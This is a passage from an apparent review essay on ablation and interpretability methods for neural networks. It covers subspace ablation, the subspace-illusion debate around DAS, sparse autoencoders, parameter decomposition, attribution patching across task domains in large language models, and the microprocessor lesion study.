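For their main comparison, Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate two that have little in common, Anti and DM1. In Anti, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which limits values to between −1 and 1.

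| Activation function | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons had at least three times as much variance during one task as during the other, and removing such neurons was enough for a double dissociation. Only 30% of neurons in the tanh networks were this specialised. Searching for a better way to divide the tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08, but rotating the coordinates raised it to 0.37. An experimenter who tested only neurons would have wrongly concluded that no removal could impair one task in the tanh networks and spare the other.

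The index can be 0.00 even if removing neurons had a selective effect. This would happen if one ablation impaired only Anti and the other impaired nothing. Saha and colleagues also set blocks to zero, so some of the damage may come from the replacement value, especially in softplus networks, where activations are normally positive.

### Results that don't rest on ablation

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also "dissociate under subspace ablation". Their evidence for this is of a different kind. They trained Q on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in the other, such as two scenes painted in the same style, and looked at which inputs ended up close together in each block.

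One experiment used 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, and a vision model called Swin-Base. It compared each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block with its 99 nearest in the content block. With a linear map, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style about 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. The corresponding ratio for content was about 5. Blocks made of whole neurons gave ratios close to 1, where 1 means no separation.

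This shows that the two kinds of information can be read from different subspaces. It doesn't show that removing the content subspace would stop the model from recognising objects but leave it able to recognise styles. Saha and colleagues propose that test as a next step.

In their motion and colour networks, they used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. This direction accounted for 77% of the variance, but projecting it out of the activations changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same was true for colour. A direction can carry a lot of information about a task without the network depending on it, just as a neuron can be highly selective without being important.

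### Could the search create the separation?

A linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers. A search with this much freedom might find a double dissociation in any network, even one that uses the same components for both tasks. As Liu and Chen note, Sutter and colleagues showed that sufficiently expressive maps can align any network with any algorithm. Linear maps are far less expressive than that, but the concern is still reasonable.

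Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, they compared the learned maps with random maps that stretch space by the same factors but in different directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers.

| Map | Average index in ten networks |
|---|---|
| Learned with the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned with shuffled answers | 0.010 |

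None of the 100 random maps tried for each network matched the learned map, so picking the best of many arbitrary maps can't explain the result.

They also tried to separate tasks that should share mechanisms. One pair was DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the two stimuli, which also needs memory. In another pair, the second task needed the same comparison as the first but also required the network to ignore irrelevant stimuli. The search evidently can't separate every pair of tasks, because even with the most favourable settings the index for these pairs never rose above 0.052. For Anti and DM1, it was 0.70 in softplus networks and 0.47 in tanh networks.

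Saha and colleagues used similar controls in their vision experiments. Shuffling the labels brought the measures of separation close to chance. They also tried to separate the exact content of an image from its category, which is impossible, and found no double dissociation. The measure for content stayed high while the measure for category collapsed. Some of the linear maps in these experiments had condition numbers of around 10,000, which is what a map in two dimensions would need to separate directions about 0.01 degrees apart. Their result doesn't depend on such extreme maps, since they also found separation at much lower condition numbers. Still, experimenters should report the condition number, because a function that can be separated only by enormous stretching isn't separable in any useful sense.

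These controls make it likely that the learned maps reflect real structure in the networks, but they don't establish what the blocks do. Each of the 11 tasks has its own input that tells the network which task to perform. If the block for Anti also carries that signal, removing the block could impair Anti in the same way that removing the German neuron impaired German, without removing the computation of the opposite direction.

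### When no single unit matters

Directions can also reveal features that experiments on single units would miss. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model and replaced some of the ordinary MLP units with units that compute simple logical combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguishes common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo".

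Removing this unit's output changed the loss by less than 0.001. Oskin then projected the direction for the same distinction out of the whole layer's output, which did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction. For another unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. He concludes that many units carry each feature, so removing one unit leaves the feature almost intact, while removing the direction removes it from all of them.

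The explanation is plausible, but the ratio of 148 is hard to interpret. The random direction had "equal norm", which might mean only that both directions had length 1. If so, activations could still be larger along the chosen direction, and projecting it out would then disturb the network more. If damage grows with the square of the disturbance, removing a direction with activations 12 times as large would do 144 times as much damage, whatever the direction represented. A size-matched control like the one Kousar and Zia used would show whether this explains the ratio. The result also comes from one small model with an unusual design.

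The damage also extended beyond the words or positions that each direction represents. Oskin reports that it was 1.6 times as concentrated on function words for the first direction and 4.2 times as concentrated on sentence boundaries for the second. If those figures compare the damage there with the damage elsewhere, removing the function-word direction did more than half as much damage at other words as at function words.

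### The subspace illusion

A direction found by searching can have the right effect even if the network never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patching, in which an experimenter replaces the part of an activation along a direction with the corresponding part from another input. Patching can make the model give the answer for that other input even if the direction doesn't carry the information the model normally uses to produce the answer.

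Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

Neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 also contains x, but nothing reads it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Patching the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, (0.71, 0.71, 0), from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, although in normal use neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2 has no information about the input. The patch uses the information from neuron 1 to activate neuron 2, which is a hidden pathway.

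The same problem arises in ablation. The table shows what happens to an input of 5 when we remove different parts of this network.

| Removed | Neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Neuron 3 | 5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The direction between neurons 1 and 2 | 2.5, −2.5, 5 | 0 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 entirely | 0, 0, 5 | 5 |

Projecting out the direction makes the output 0 for every input, just as deleting neuron 3 does. Neuron 3 still has the information, but the output no longer reflects it. The projection makes neuron 2 negative, which never happens normally, and neuron 2 then cancels neuron 3's contribution. If the output served only task A, this would be a clean selective loss.

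We can detect the mistake by deleting both neurons 1 and 2, which together contain the whole direction. Deleting them does no harm. When removing a direction does more damage than removing a larger space that contains it, the damage can't come only from losing what the direction carried. Setting the activation along this direction to its average instead of zero doesn't reveal the mistake, because the output then becomes the average input, whatever the actual input is.

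Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They patched between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They searched for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that has a chosen effect when patched. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed and how often the model's answer changed. When a patch removes more than 100% of the lead, the wrong name is ahead on average.

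| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that affects later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. That leaves plenty of room for directions like neuron 1 in the small network. Patching one direction in the layer removed almost half the lead, but patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all, the same pattern as in the table for the small network. The direction in the residual stream passed the researchers' checks and further tests of how later heads use it.

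### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find them.

They argue in part that the test for illusions also rejects a direction everyone accepts. In the small network, they apply the test to neuron 3. The part of neuron 3's axis that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5, so the test would classify neuron 3 as an illusion.

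That calculation depends on using a vector with length less than 1. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales such vectors to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. With the rescaled vector, the activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The test still fails here because it also accepts the misleading direction. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same relevant part. The test is more useful in a layer with 768 outputs.

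Makelov and colleagues also concede that one can rotate the small network's hidden layer so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. The distinction between the two directions therefore depends partly on how one describes the network. They argue that this isn't true in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate components.

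The other main disagreement is whether the direction in layer 8 does anything worth explaining. Wu and colleagues also found that about 4% of answers changed, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the right name's lead can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance if the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half the lead is important even if it can't change the answer by itself.

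The example of 0.505 isn't representative here. The right name normally leads by about 3.5 logits, which makes it about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that lead would reduce the ratio to about 6.5. An effect this large on the model's confidence needs an explanation, even though DAS found nothing in the layer that controls the answer.

Later experiments suggest that subspace searches will use a misleading pathway if one is available. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in models and then trained DAS on those models. Excluding pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task depended mostly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising abnormal activations in later layers during the search cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't show how common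 such pathways are in ordinary models.

Ablation probably gives misleading results more easily than patching, because many disturbances can prevent the right answer, while a misleading patch has to produce one particular answer. An experimenter who searches for the direction that most damages task A and least damages task B therefore runs a considerable risk of being misled. Saha and colleagues reduced this risk by training their blocks to contain enough information for each task, although they used an estimate of the dissociation to choose between versions of the map.

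### Removing features and erasing concepts

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to remove a feature without weakening everything that overlaps with it. It approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and most of the strengths f are zero on any given input. To ablate feature 1, the experimenter subtracts f₁d₁. This removes only feature 1's contribution on that input, whereas projecting out d₁ removes everything along d₁, including contributions from other features.

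In the triangle of features, if only feature 2 is present, f₁ is 0, so subtracting feature 1's contribution changes nothing, while projecting out its direction would reduce feature 2's strength by a quarter. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting 1 × (1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.87), which is exactly feature 2.

This requires an accurate estimate of f₁. The dot product of (0.5, 0.87) with feature 1's direction is only 0.5, because feature 2 interferes. An autoencoder that used 0.5 as the strength would leave (0, 0.87), and feature 2 would lose a quarter of its strength. Errors in the autoencoder therefore cause the same side effects it was supposed to prevent.

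In Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 Small, removing a feature for one name barely affected other names. But the most selective features weren't the most important, much as Morcos and colleagues had found for units in image classifiers. The correlation between a feature's selectivity and the effect of removing it was −0.56.

The features' effects also depended on the wording. Munigety tested them with unfamiliar words, names left out of training, and prompts in a different form. The features often remained active in the same way, but removing them had much less effect. The effect of the most important attention head for the task depended less on wording. Copying its output from an intact prompt into an altered one restored 102% of the lead on the original prompts and 96% after rewording. Removing a feature may therefore cause a selective loss only in the kind of sentence the experimenter tested.

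Erasing a whole concept, such as grammatical number or sentiment, can also erase other concepts that are correlated with it. Iterative nullspace projection keeps removing directions until a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for sentiment and topic, and in the experimenter's texts, restaurant reviews are usually positive and film reviews usually negative. If topic matches sentiment in 80% of the texts, a classifier can still guess sentiment from topic with 80% accuracy after the experimenter removes the sentiment direction, so the procedure removes the topic direction too.

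The model then does worse at telling restaurants from films because erasing "sentiment" also erased topic information that was correlated with it in the data. An experimenter who missed this might conclude that the model uses sentiment to recognise topics. Using equal numbers of positive and negative reviews for each topic prevents this mistake. An experiment on grammatical number would similarly need to balance singular and plural subjects across sentence length, position and vocabulary. Nobody can balance every property of a text, so a loss after concept erasure may always come partly from something correlated with the concept.

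### Removing parts of the weights

All the methods so far remove part of an activation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for mechanisms in the weights instead. They write the network's weights as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and train these components to satisfy three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. On any one input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. And each one must be simple, which means roughly that it involves few directions. A mechanism, on this account, is a part of the weights that one can ablate without changing the output on any input that doesn't use it.

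When a weight matrix stores three features in two neurons, each column holds the direction for one feature, so the matrix splits naturally into three components, each with one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 2 is present, removing feature 1's component changes nothing, because that component is multiplied by feature 1's value, which is zero. If features 1 and 2 are both present, removing feature 1's component leaves exactly feature 2. No projection of the activations could do this, whichever directions it removed. Similarly, in the packed network of small circuits described earlier, subtracting one circuit's weights removes that circuit and leaves the others almost unchanged.

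The original method was expensive to run and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with one that builds random ablation into training:

1. Divide each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction.
2. For each input, predict how important each piece is, from g = 0 (not needed) to g = 1 (needed in full).
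3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Train the pieces and the predictions so that the output stays the same while as many values of g as possible are close to zero.

Needed pieces keep their full strength, while each unneeded piece gets a random strength between zero and full. The network must give the same output whatever the random strengths are.

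This method deals with some of the weaknesses of ordinary ablation. The experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance that the units are neurons, heads or perpendicular directions. The method is also less likely to miss duplicates. If either of two pieces is enough for a task, it has to mark at least one as important, because it sometimes removes nearly all of both together. Which one it marks may be arbitrary.

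The method introduces new assumptions, namely that each input needs only a small part of the network and that the important parts are simple in the particular sense that the training rewards. A computation that uses most of the weights on every input would have no useful decomposition. The results also hold only for the kinds of input used in training, since a piece that never matters on those inputs could matter on others. Because the search favors pieces that can be removed on many inputs, finding such pieces is partly built into the method. It is more informative to measure how few pieces are enough on each input, and whether this still holds on new inputs.

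The first tests used small networks with known mechanisms, including some with features in superposition. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with induction heads, and they found pieces of GPT-2 Small's weights associated with concepts such as golf and basketball.

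Even a perfect decomposition would not settle premise 5. It could show that a piece of the weights is needed for German text and can be removed on English text without any effect. But that piece might still be what signals to later layers that the text is German.

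## Removing task-specific parts across many tasks in language models

Comparing task A with a single control task is weak evidence for premise 1, that the loss is specific, because removing even a neuron that serves ten abilities will usually leave a randomly chosen control task unharmed. In a more demanding design, the experimenter finds the most important parts for each of many tasks, removes each set in turn, and measures performance on every task after each removal. This table gives invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

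| Parts removed | Agreement | Addition | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important for agreement | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| Most important for addition | 3 | 40 | 6 |
| Most important for capital cities | 5 | 8 | 25 |

If each task has its own parts, the drops on the diagonal should be larger than the others. Li and Subramani measure this with a specificity gap, which is the drop on a task when its own parts are removed minus the average drop on that task when another task's parts are removed. For agreement, the gap is 30 − (3 + 5)/2 = 26 points.

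The gap compares drops on a single task, so it isn't larger just because the task is fragile and has large drops all the way down its column. A set of parts that damages every task raises the gap for its own task but lowers the gaps for the others, because its damage counts towards their averages. If each drop were just the sum of how destructive the set is and how fragile the task is, the gaps would average exactly zero. An average well above zero therefore requires some match between sets and tasks.

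### Attribution patching

Large models have more than a million neurons, so ablating them one at a time is impractical. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once. It needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). A neuron's score is

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

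The gradient is the rate at which the right answer's lead over the alternative changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron activates at 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Replacing 3 with 1 should then reduce the lead of "are" by about 0.4. A neuron that distinguishes the two nouns but has no effect on the verb has a gradient of 0, so it scores 0. The score therefore avoids the main weakness of class selectivity, which measures only how a neuron responds.

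The score is a linear approximation, so it can miss a neuron whose effect is flat near its current activation and steep further away. One common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Another, RelP, uses different rules to trace the answer back through the layers.

### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to eight language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tasks about the physical world and nine about people. Their six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they chose the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version of the problem. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

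| Domain | Its neurons replaced, its own tasks | Its neurons replaced, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons replaced, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall averages given earlier, 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains, depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has the largest effect and supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would give averages of about 19 and 2.4, still a ratio of eight to one.

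This is strong evidence of selective loss. Han and colleagues never tested a set of neurons on the task they had used to choose it, so that choice didn't inflate the within-domain drops. All the sets in a model are the same size, so sets from other domains act as controls, and they are stricter than random neurons because each contains neurons that matter a good deal for something. The pattern holds in every model, with within-domain drops at least six times as large as cross-domain ones.

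Han and colleagues tested in two ways whether tasks in the same domain use the same neurons only because their prompts contain similar words. Both tests used the overlap between tasks' neurons, measured with the Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

First, they repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. If wording alone produced the four groups, all four should have appeared in GPT-2 Small too, but only the division between language and everything else did. When the language tasks were excluded, tasks overlapped nearly as much across domains as within them.

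Second, they grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in vocabulary or meaning, and compared these groups with the four domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best measure of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than expected from the similarity of their prompts, whichever measure the researchers used.

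The evidence for task-specific parts is weakest for social reasoning. Removing social-reasoning neurons hurt performance on social tasks more than on other tasks, but the difference across the six models wasn't statistically significant.

### What a minimally different input removes

Replacing activations with those from a minimally different problem keeps each neuron close to its normal range and changes only what differs between the two problems. In the invented network described earlier, with output r × s × (a + b), copying the context signal s or the constant r from another addition problem did not change the output. Han and colleagues' method therefore tends not to select neurons that only signal that a text contains arithmetic, or that keep activations at a usable size.

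But this also makes the small cross-domain drops harder to interpret. Suppose the language neurons help a model to parse "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five". The alternative problem starts with "two hundred and sixteen" and has the same grammar, so neurons that only parse the grammar would have nearly the same activations on both problems. Swapping those activations would do little or no harm, even if the model couldn't do the sum without those neurons.

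Further ablations by Han and colleagues largely answer this objection. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also replaced activations with averages and with zeros, which remove what the two problems have in common. Replacing the language neurons' activations in these ways still lowered scores in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points.

However, these ablations used the same sets of neurons. Attribution patching had already left out any neuron that behaves the same way on both versions of a problem, and it scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. In "The keys on the table", a neuron that detects the plural at "keys" and does nothing at "table" would therefore not be among the language neurons. The experiment shows that the neurons that determine the answers to grammar questions matter little for arithmetic, but not that the model can do arithmetic without the parts it uses to read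 sentences.

Scoring at the last token may also favour neurons that promote particular kinds of answer. Tasks in a domain often have similar answers, such as numbers or emotions, so they might share neurons that promote number words, for example, without sharing any reasoning. The controls for semantic similarity don't rule this out, because they compared prompts, not answers. The GPT-2 results can't test this explanation either, because the model usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem, so few of its neurons would carry the difference between the versions to the output. But Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks share neurons even when one uses digits and another spells out the numbers, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation.

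### How much ability remains

Han and colleagues score a model on pairs of problems and give credit only if it gets both right, so guessing would score 25%. The intact models average 81% to 85% in each domain. Subtracting the drops in the table leaves roughly 64% for language, 53% for formal reasoning, 65% for physical reasoning and 75% for social reasoning, all far above chance.

The lowest possible score here is zero, which is below chance. If the replaced neurons carried everything that distinguishes one problem from the other, the model would answer the alternative problem every time and get that score. The remaining accuracy must therefore come from information outside the chosen neurons.

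Replacements that don't point to a wrong answer do much less damage. These are the drops within each domain in Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points:

| Domain | Values from the alternative problem | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues rightly point out that the losses stay selective under all three methods. But the model keeps most of its ability when the neurons carry no information about the problem rather than false information. Backups might explain some of this remaining ability. The results support the claim that language tasks depend on these neurons more than other tasks do, but not that the model can't handle language without them.

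Removing more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. In the same model, replacing the values of 0.1% of neurons with those from the alternative problem lowered performance by 18.3 points within a domain and about 2 points across domains, with all four domains weighted equally. Replacing 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage fell from about nine to one to less than three to one.

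### Whole blocks and single neurons

Li and Subramani used the five small models described earlier to ask whether the answer depends on the size of the parts. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, list the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores.
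2. Call the parts that appear on at least half of these lists the task's circuit.
3. Set the circuit's activations to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons. They also measured reuse, the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
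| Specificity gap, heads and blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Median reuse, heads and blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Median reuse, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Removing a task's own heads and blocks damaged it barely more than removing another task's. Removing its own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's neurons, but the important neurons varied so much between examples of the same task that the circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example.

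The composition of the larger circuits explains much of the first result. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. A model can do very little without its MLP blocks, so removing these circuits should be expected to impair other tasks too. When Li and Subramani included only the top 1% of heads and blocks, the damage from removing the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

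An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If two tasks each rely on 100 of them, chosen at random, the tasks will share about one neuron on average, but both will depend on the block. An experimenter would correctly find almost no overlap between the tasks when removing individual neurons, and complete overlap when removing whole blocks.

The task with Mary and John may explain why reuse is so low among neurons. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined the task further in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features, which gave similar results to neurons overall. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Removing the features listed for each individual example lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent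 the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. If so, the network may have no fixed set of neurons for the task.

Even the neuron circuits are only relatively specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks. A task can also appear unaffected because the model was already guessing. The same model got 51% on Boolean logic, where guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%.

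For heads and blocks, switching attribution methods can also change the identified circuit more than switching tasks does. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. For neurons, switching tasks changed the circuit more. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped. Wu and colleagues, faced with a similar disagreement over Chinese and English neurons, concluded only that most models have some language-specific structure that can be located, since no other claim held up under a change of method.

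### Random sets of the same size

Removing many parts may do harm whichever parts they are. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of parts from outside it, with the same number of heads, blocks or neurons:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 100%, and its score falls to 80% without the random set and to 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. The random set can't always be as large as the circuit. The addition circuit includes 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the random set.

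Removing a part that every task needs will do more damage than removing a random part on every task, so the comparison with random sets also can't show that a part is task-specific. With EAP-IG, circuits of heads and blocks had an average necessity of 0.56, so removing them did far more damage than removing random sets, yet their specificity gap was only 0.7 points.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons chosen for their role in grammar, about 1.1% of the model's total, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time. This comparison shows that the chosen neurons matter for the model's predictions, but not whether they matter less for arithmetic or facts.

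In other cases, comparison with a random set removes the evidence for localisation. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), models made errors like those of people with aphasia after researchers disturbed units selected by a localising test. Disturbing equally large random sets reproduced the overall pattern of errors just as well. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the match to the selected units, though it leaves open whether the two kinds of damage differ in finer detail.

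### Is there a language network?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement, with five that use language for other purposes, such as recalling capital cities. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of performance when the rest of the model received activations from a different input. This tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, whereas the experiments above test whether it is necessary.

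If models had a unified language network, circuits for the formal tasks should overlap heavily. The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for two formal tasks and 0.11 between circuits for a formal and a functional task. Every circuit included all the MLP blocks.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each task using another task's circuit. On a scale where 0 is the fully corrupted model and 1 the intact one, the median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. They take this as some evidence of a division between form and function. However, a median of 0.11 means that one formal task's circuit usually can't perform another formal task. These circuits consisted of connections between components, and the division appeared more clearly when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead.

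Han and colleagues found a much clearer language group than Hanna and colleagues did, perhaps partly because their methods differed. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement between words like "this" or "these" and a noun, so some overlap within the group is unsurprising. They also compared only the top 0.1% of neurons, and the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 4.3 to 1.4 when they used the top 5%. Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits were far larger, and their "neurons" were the individual numbers in the outputs of heads and blocks. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times more of these output numbers than neurons inside the MLP layers to account for the same behaviour. The models also differed in size, with 2 to 8 billion parameters in one study and 24 to 123 billion in the other.

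Hanna and colleagues also criticise an earlier claim to have found a language network. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that setting them to zero impaired language performance. Hanna and colleagues reply that some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. A search for large differences could easily select these neurons, and zeroing them would damage the model regardless of what they represent.

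This objection is plausible but needs qualifying, because large activations alone wouldn't get a neuron selected. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) follows AlKhamissi and colleagues' procedure and ranks neurons by a t-statistic, which is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 20, so the ratio doesn't change.

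An outlier could still be selected if its activation is very steady. Suppose a neuron's activation is always within a few units of 1,000, but reliably 2 units higher on sentences than on non-words. With enough examples, the neuron would have a high t-statistic, and zeroing it would remove the whole 1,000. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages would test whether this matters, because it would remove the difference of 2 but keep the 1,000. Hanna and colleagues' argument is a good reason to run that test, but it doesn't establish that outliers produced the original result. Han and colleagues' main experiment is much less exposed to this problem. A neuron whose activation hardly changes between two versions of a problem gets a low attribution score unless its gradient is very large, and swapping its activation between versions makes little difference to its value.

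### Distinct neurons and modules

Han and colleagues conclude that large language models have a modular architecture because tasks from different domains rely on "largely distinct sets of neurons". But different tasks in the same domain also rely on largely distinct neurons. The Jaccard index for tasks in the same domain is 12.9%, which means that two sets of 1,000 top neurons share about 230. For tasks in different domains the index is 3.0%, which means that they share about 60. That is still far more than chance would predict, since two random sets of that size, each 0.1% of the model, would share about one.

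A network could also produce a clean diagonal without any dedicated neurons. In the earlier example of 20,000 circuits packed into 10,000 neurons, deleting the 20 neurons that carry one circuit destroys it but weakens fewer than 4% of the others. Among 45 other circuits chosen at random, the deletion would weaken fewer than two on average.

Randomly packed circuits would not, however, fall into four groups that match language and three kinds of reasoning, so Han and colleagues' results are good evidence that related tasks tend to share influential neurons. These results are compatible with both modules and a gradual arrangement in which tasks with more similar computations share more neurons. Testing tasks that lie between two domains, such as predicting what a person believes about a falling object, could distinguish the two. If the network has modules, such a task should depend on the neurons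 important to each domain, and each set should do the same job as it does in that domain. If the arrangement is gradual, many of the task's most important neurons might belong to neither set.

Shared neurons wouldn't rule out modules either. Saha and colleagues separated tasks by subspace in small networks where removing sets of neurons could not.

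## Trying the inference on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can look up what a neuron in a language model is for, so it's hard to tell when an ablation has led to the wrong conclusion. We do know how some other systems work, because engineers designed them or researchers trained them to work in a particular way. If an experimenter ablates parts of such a system and infers their functions from selective loss, we can compare the conclusions with the truth.

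### One transistor and three video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed it and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

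| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

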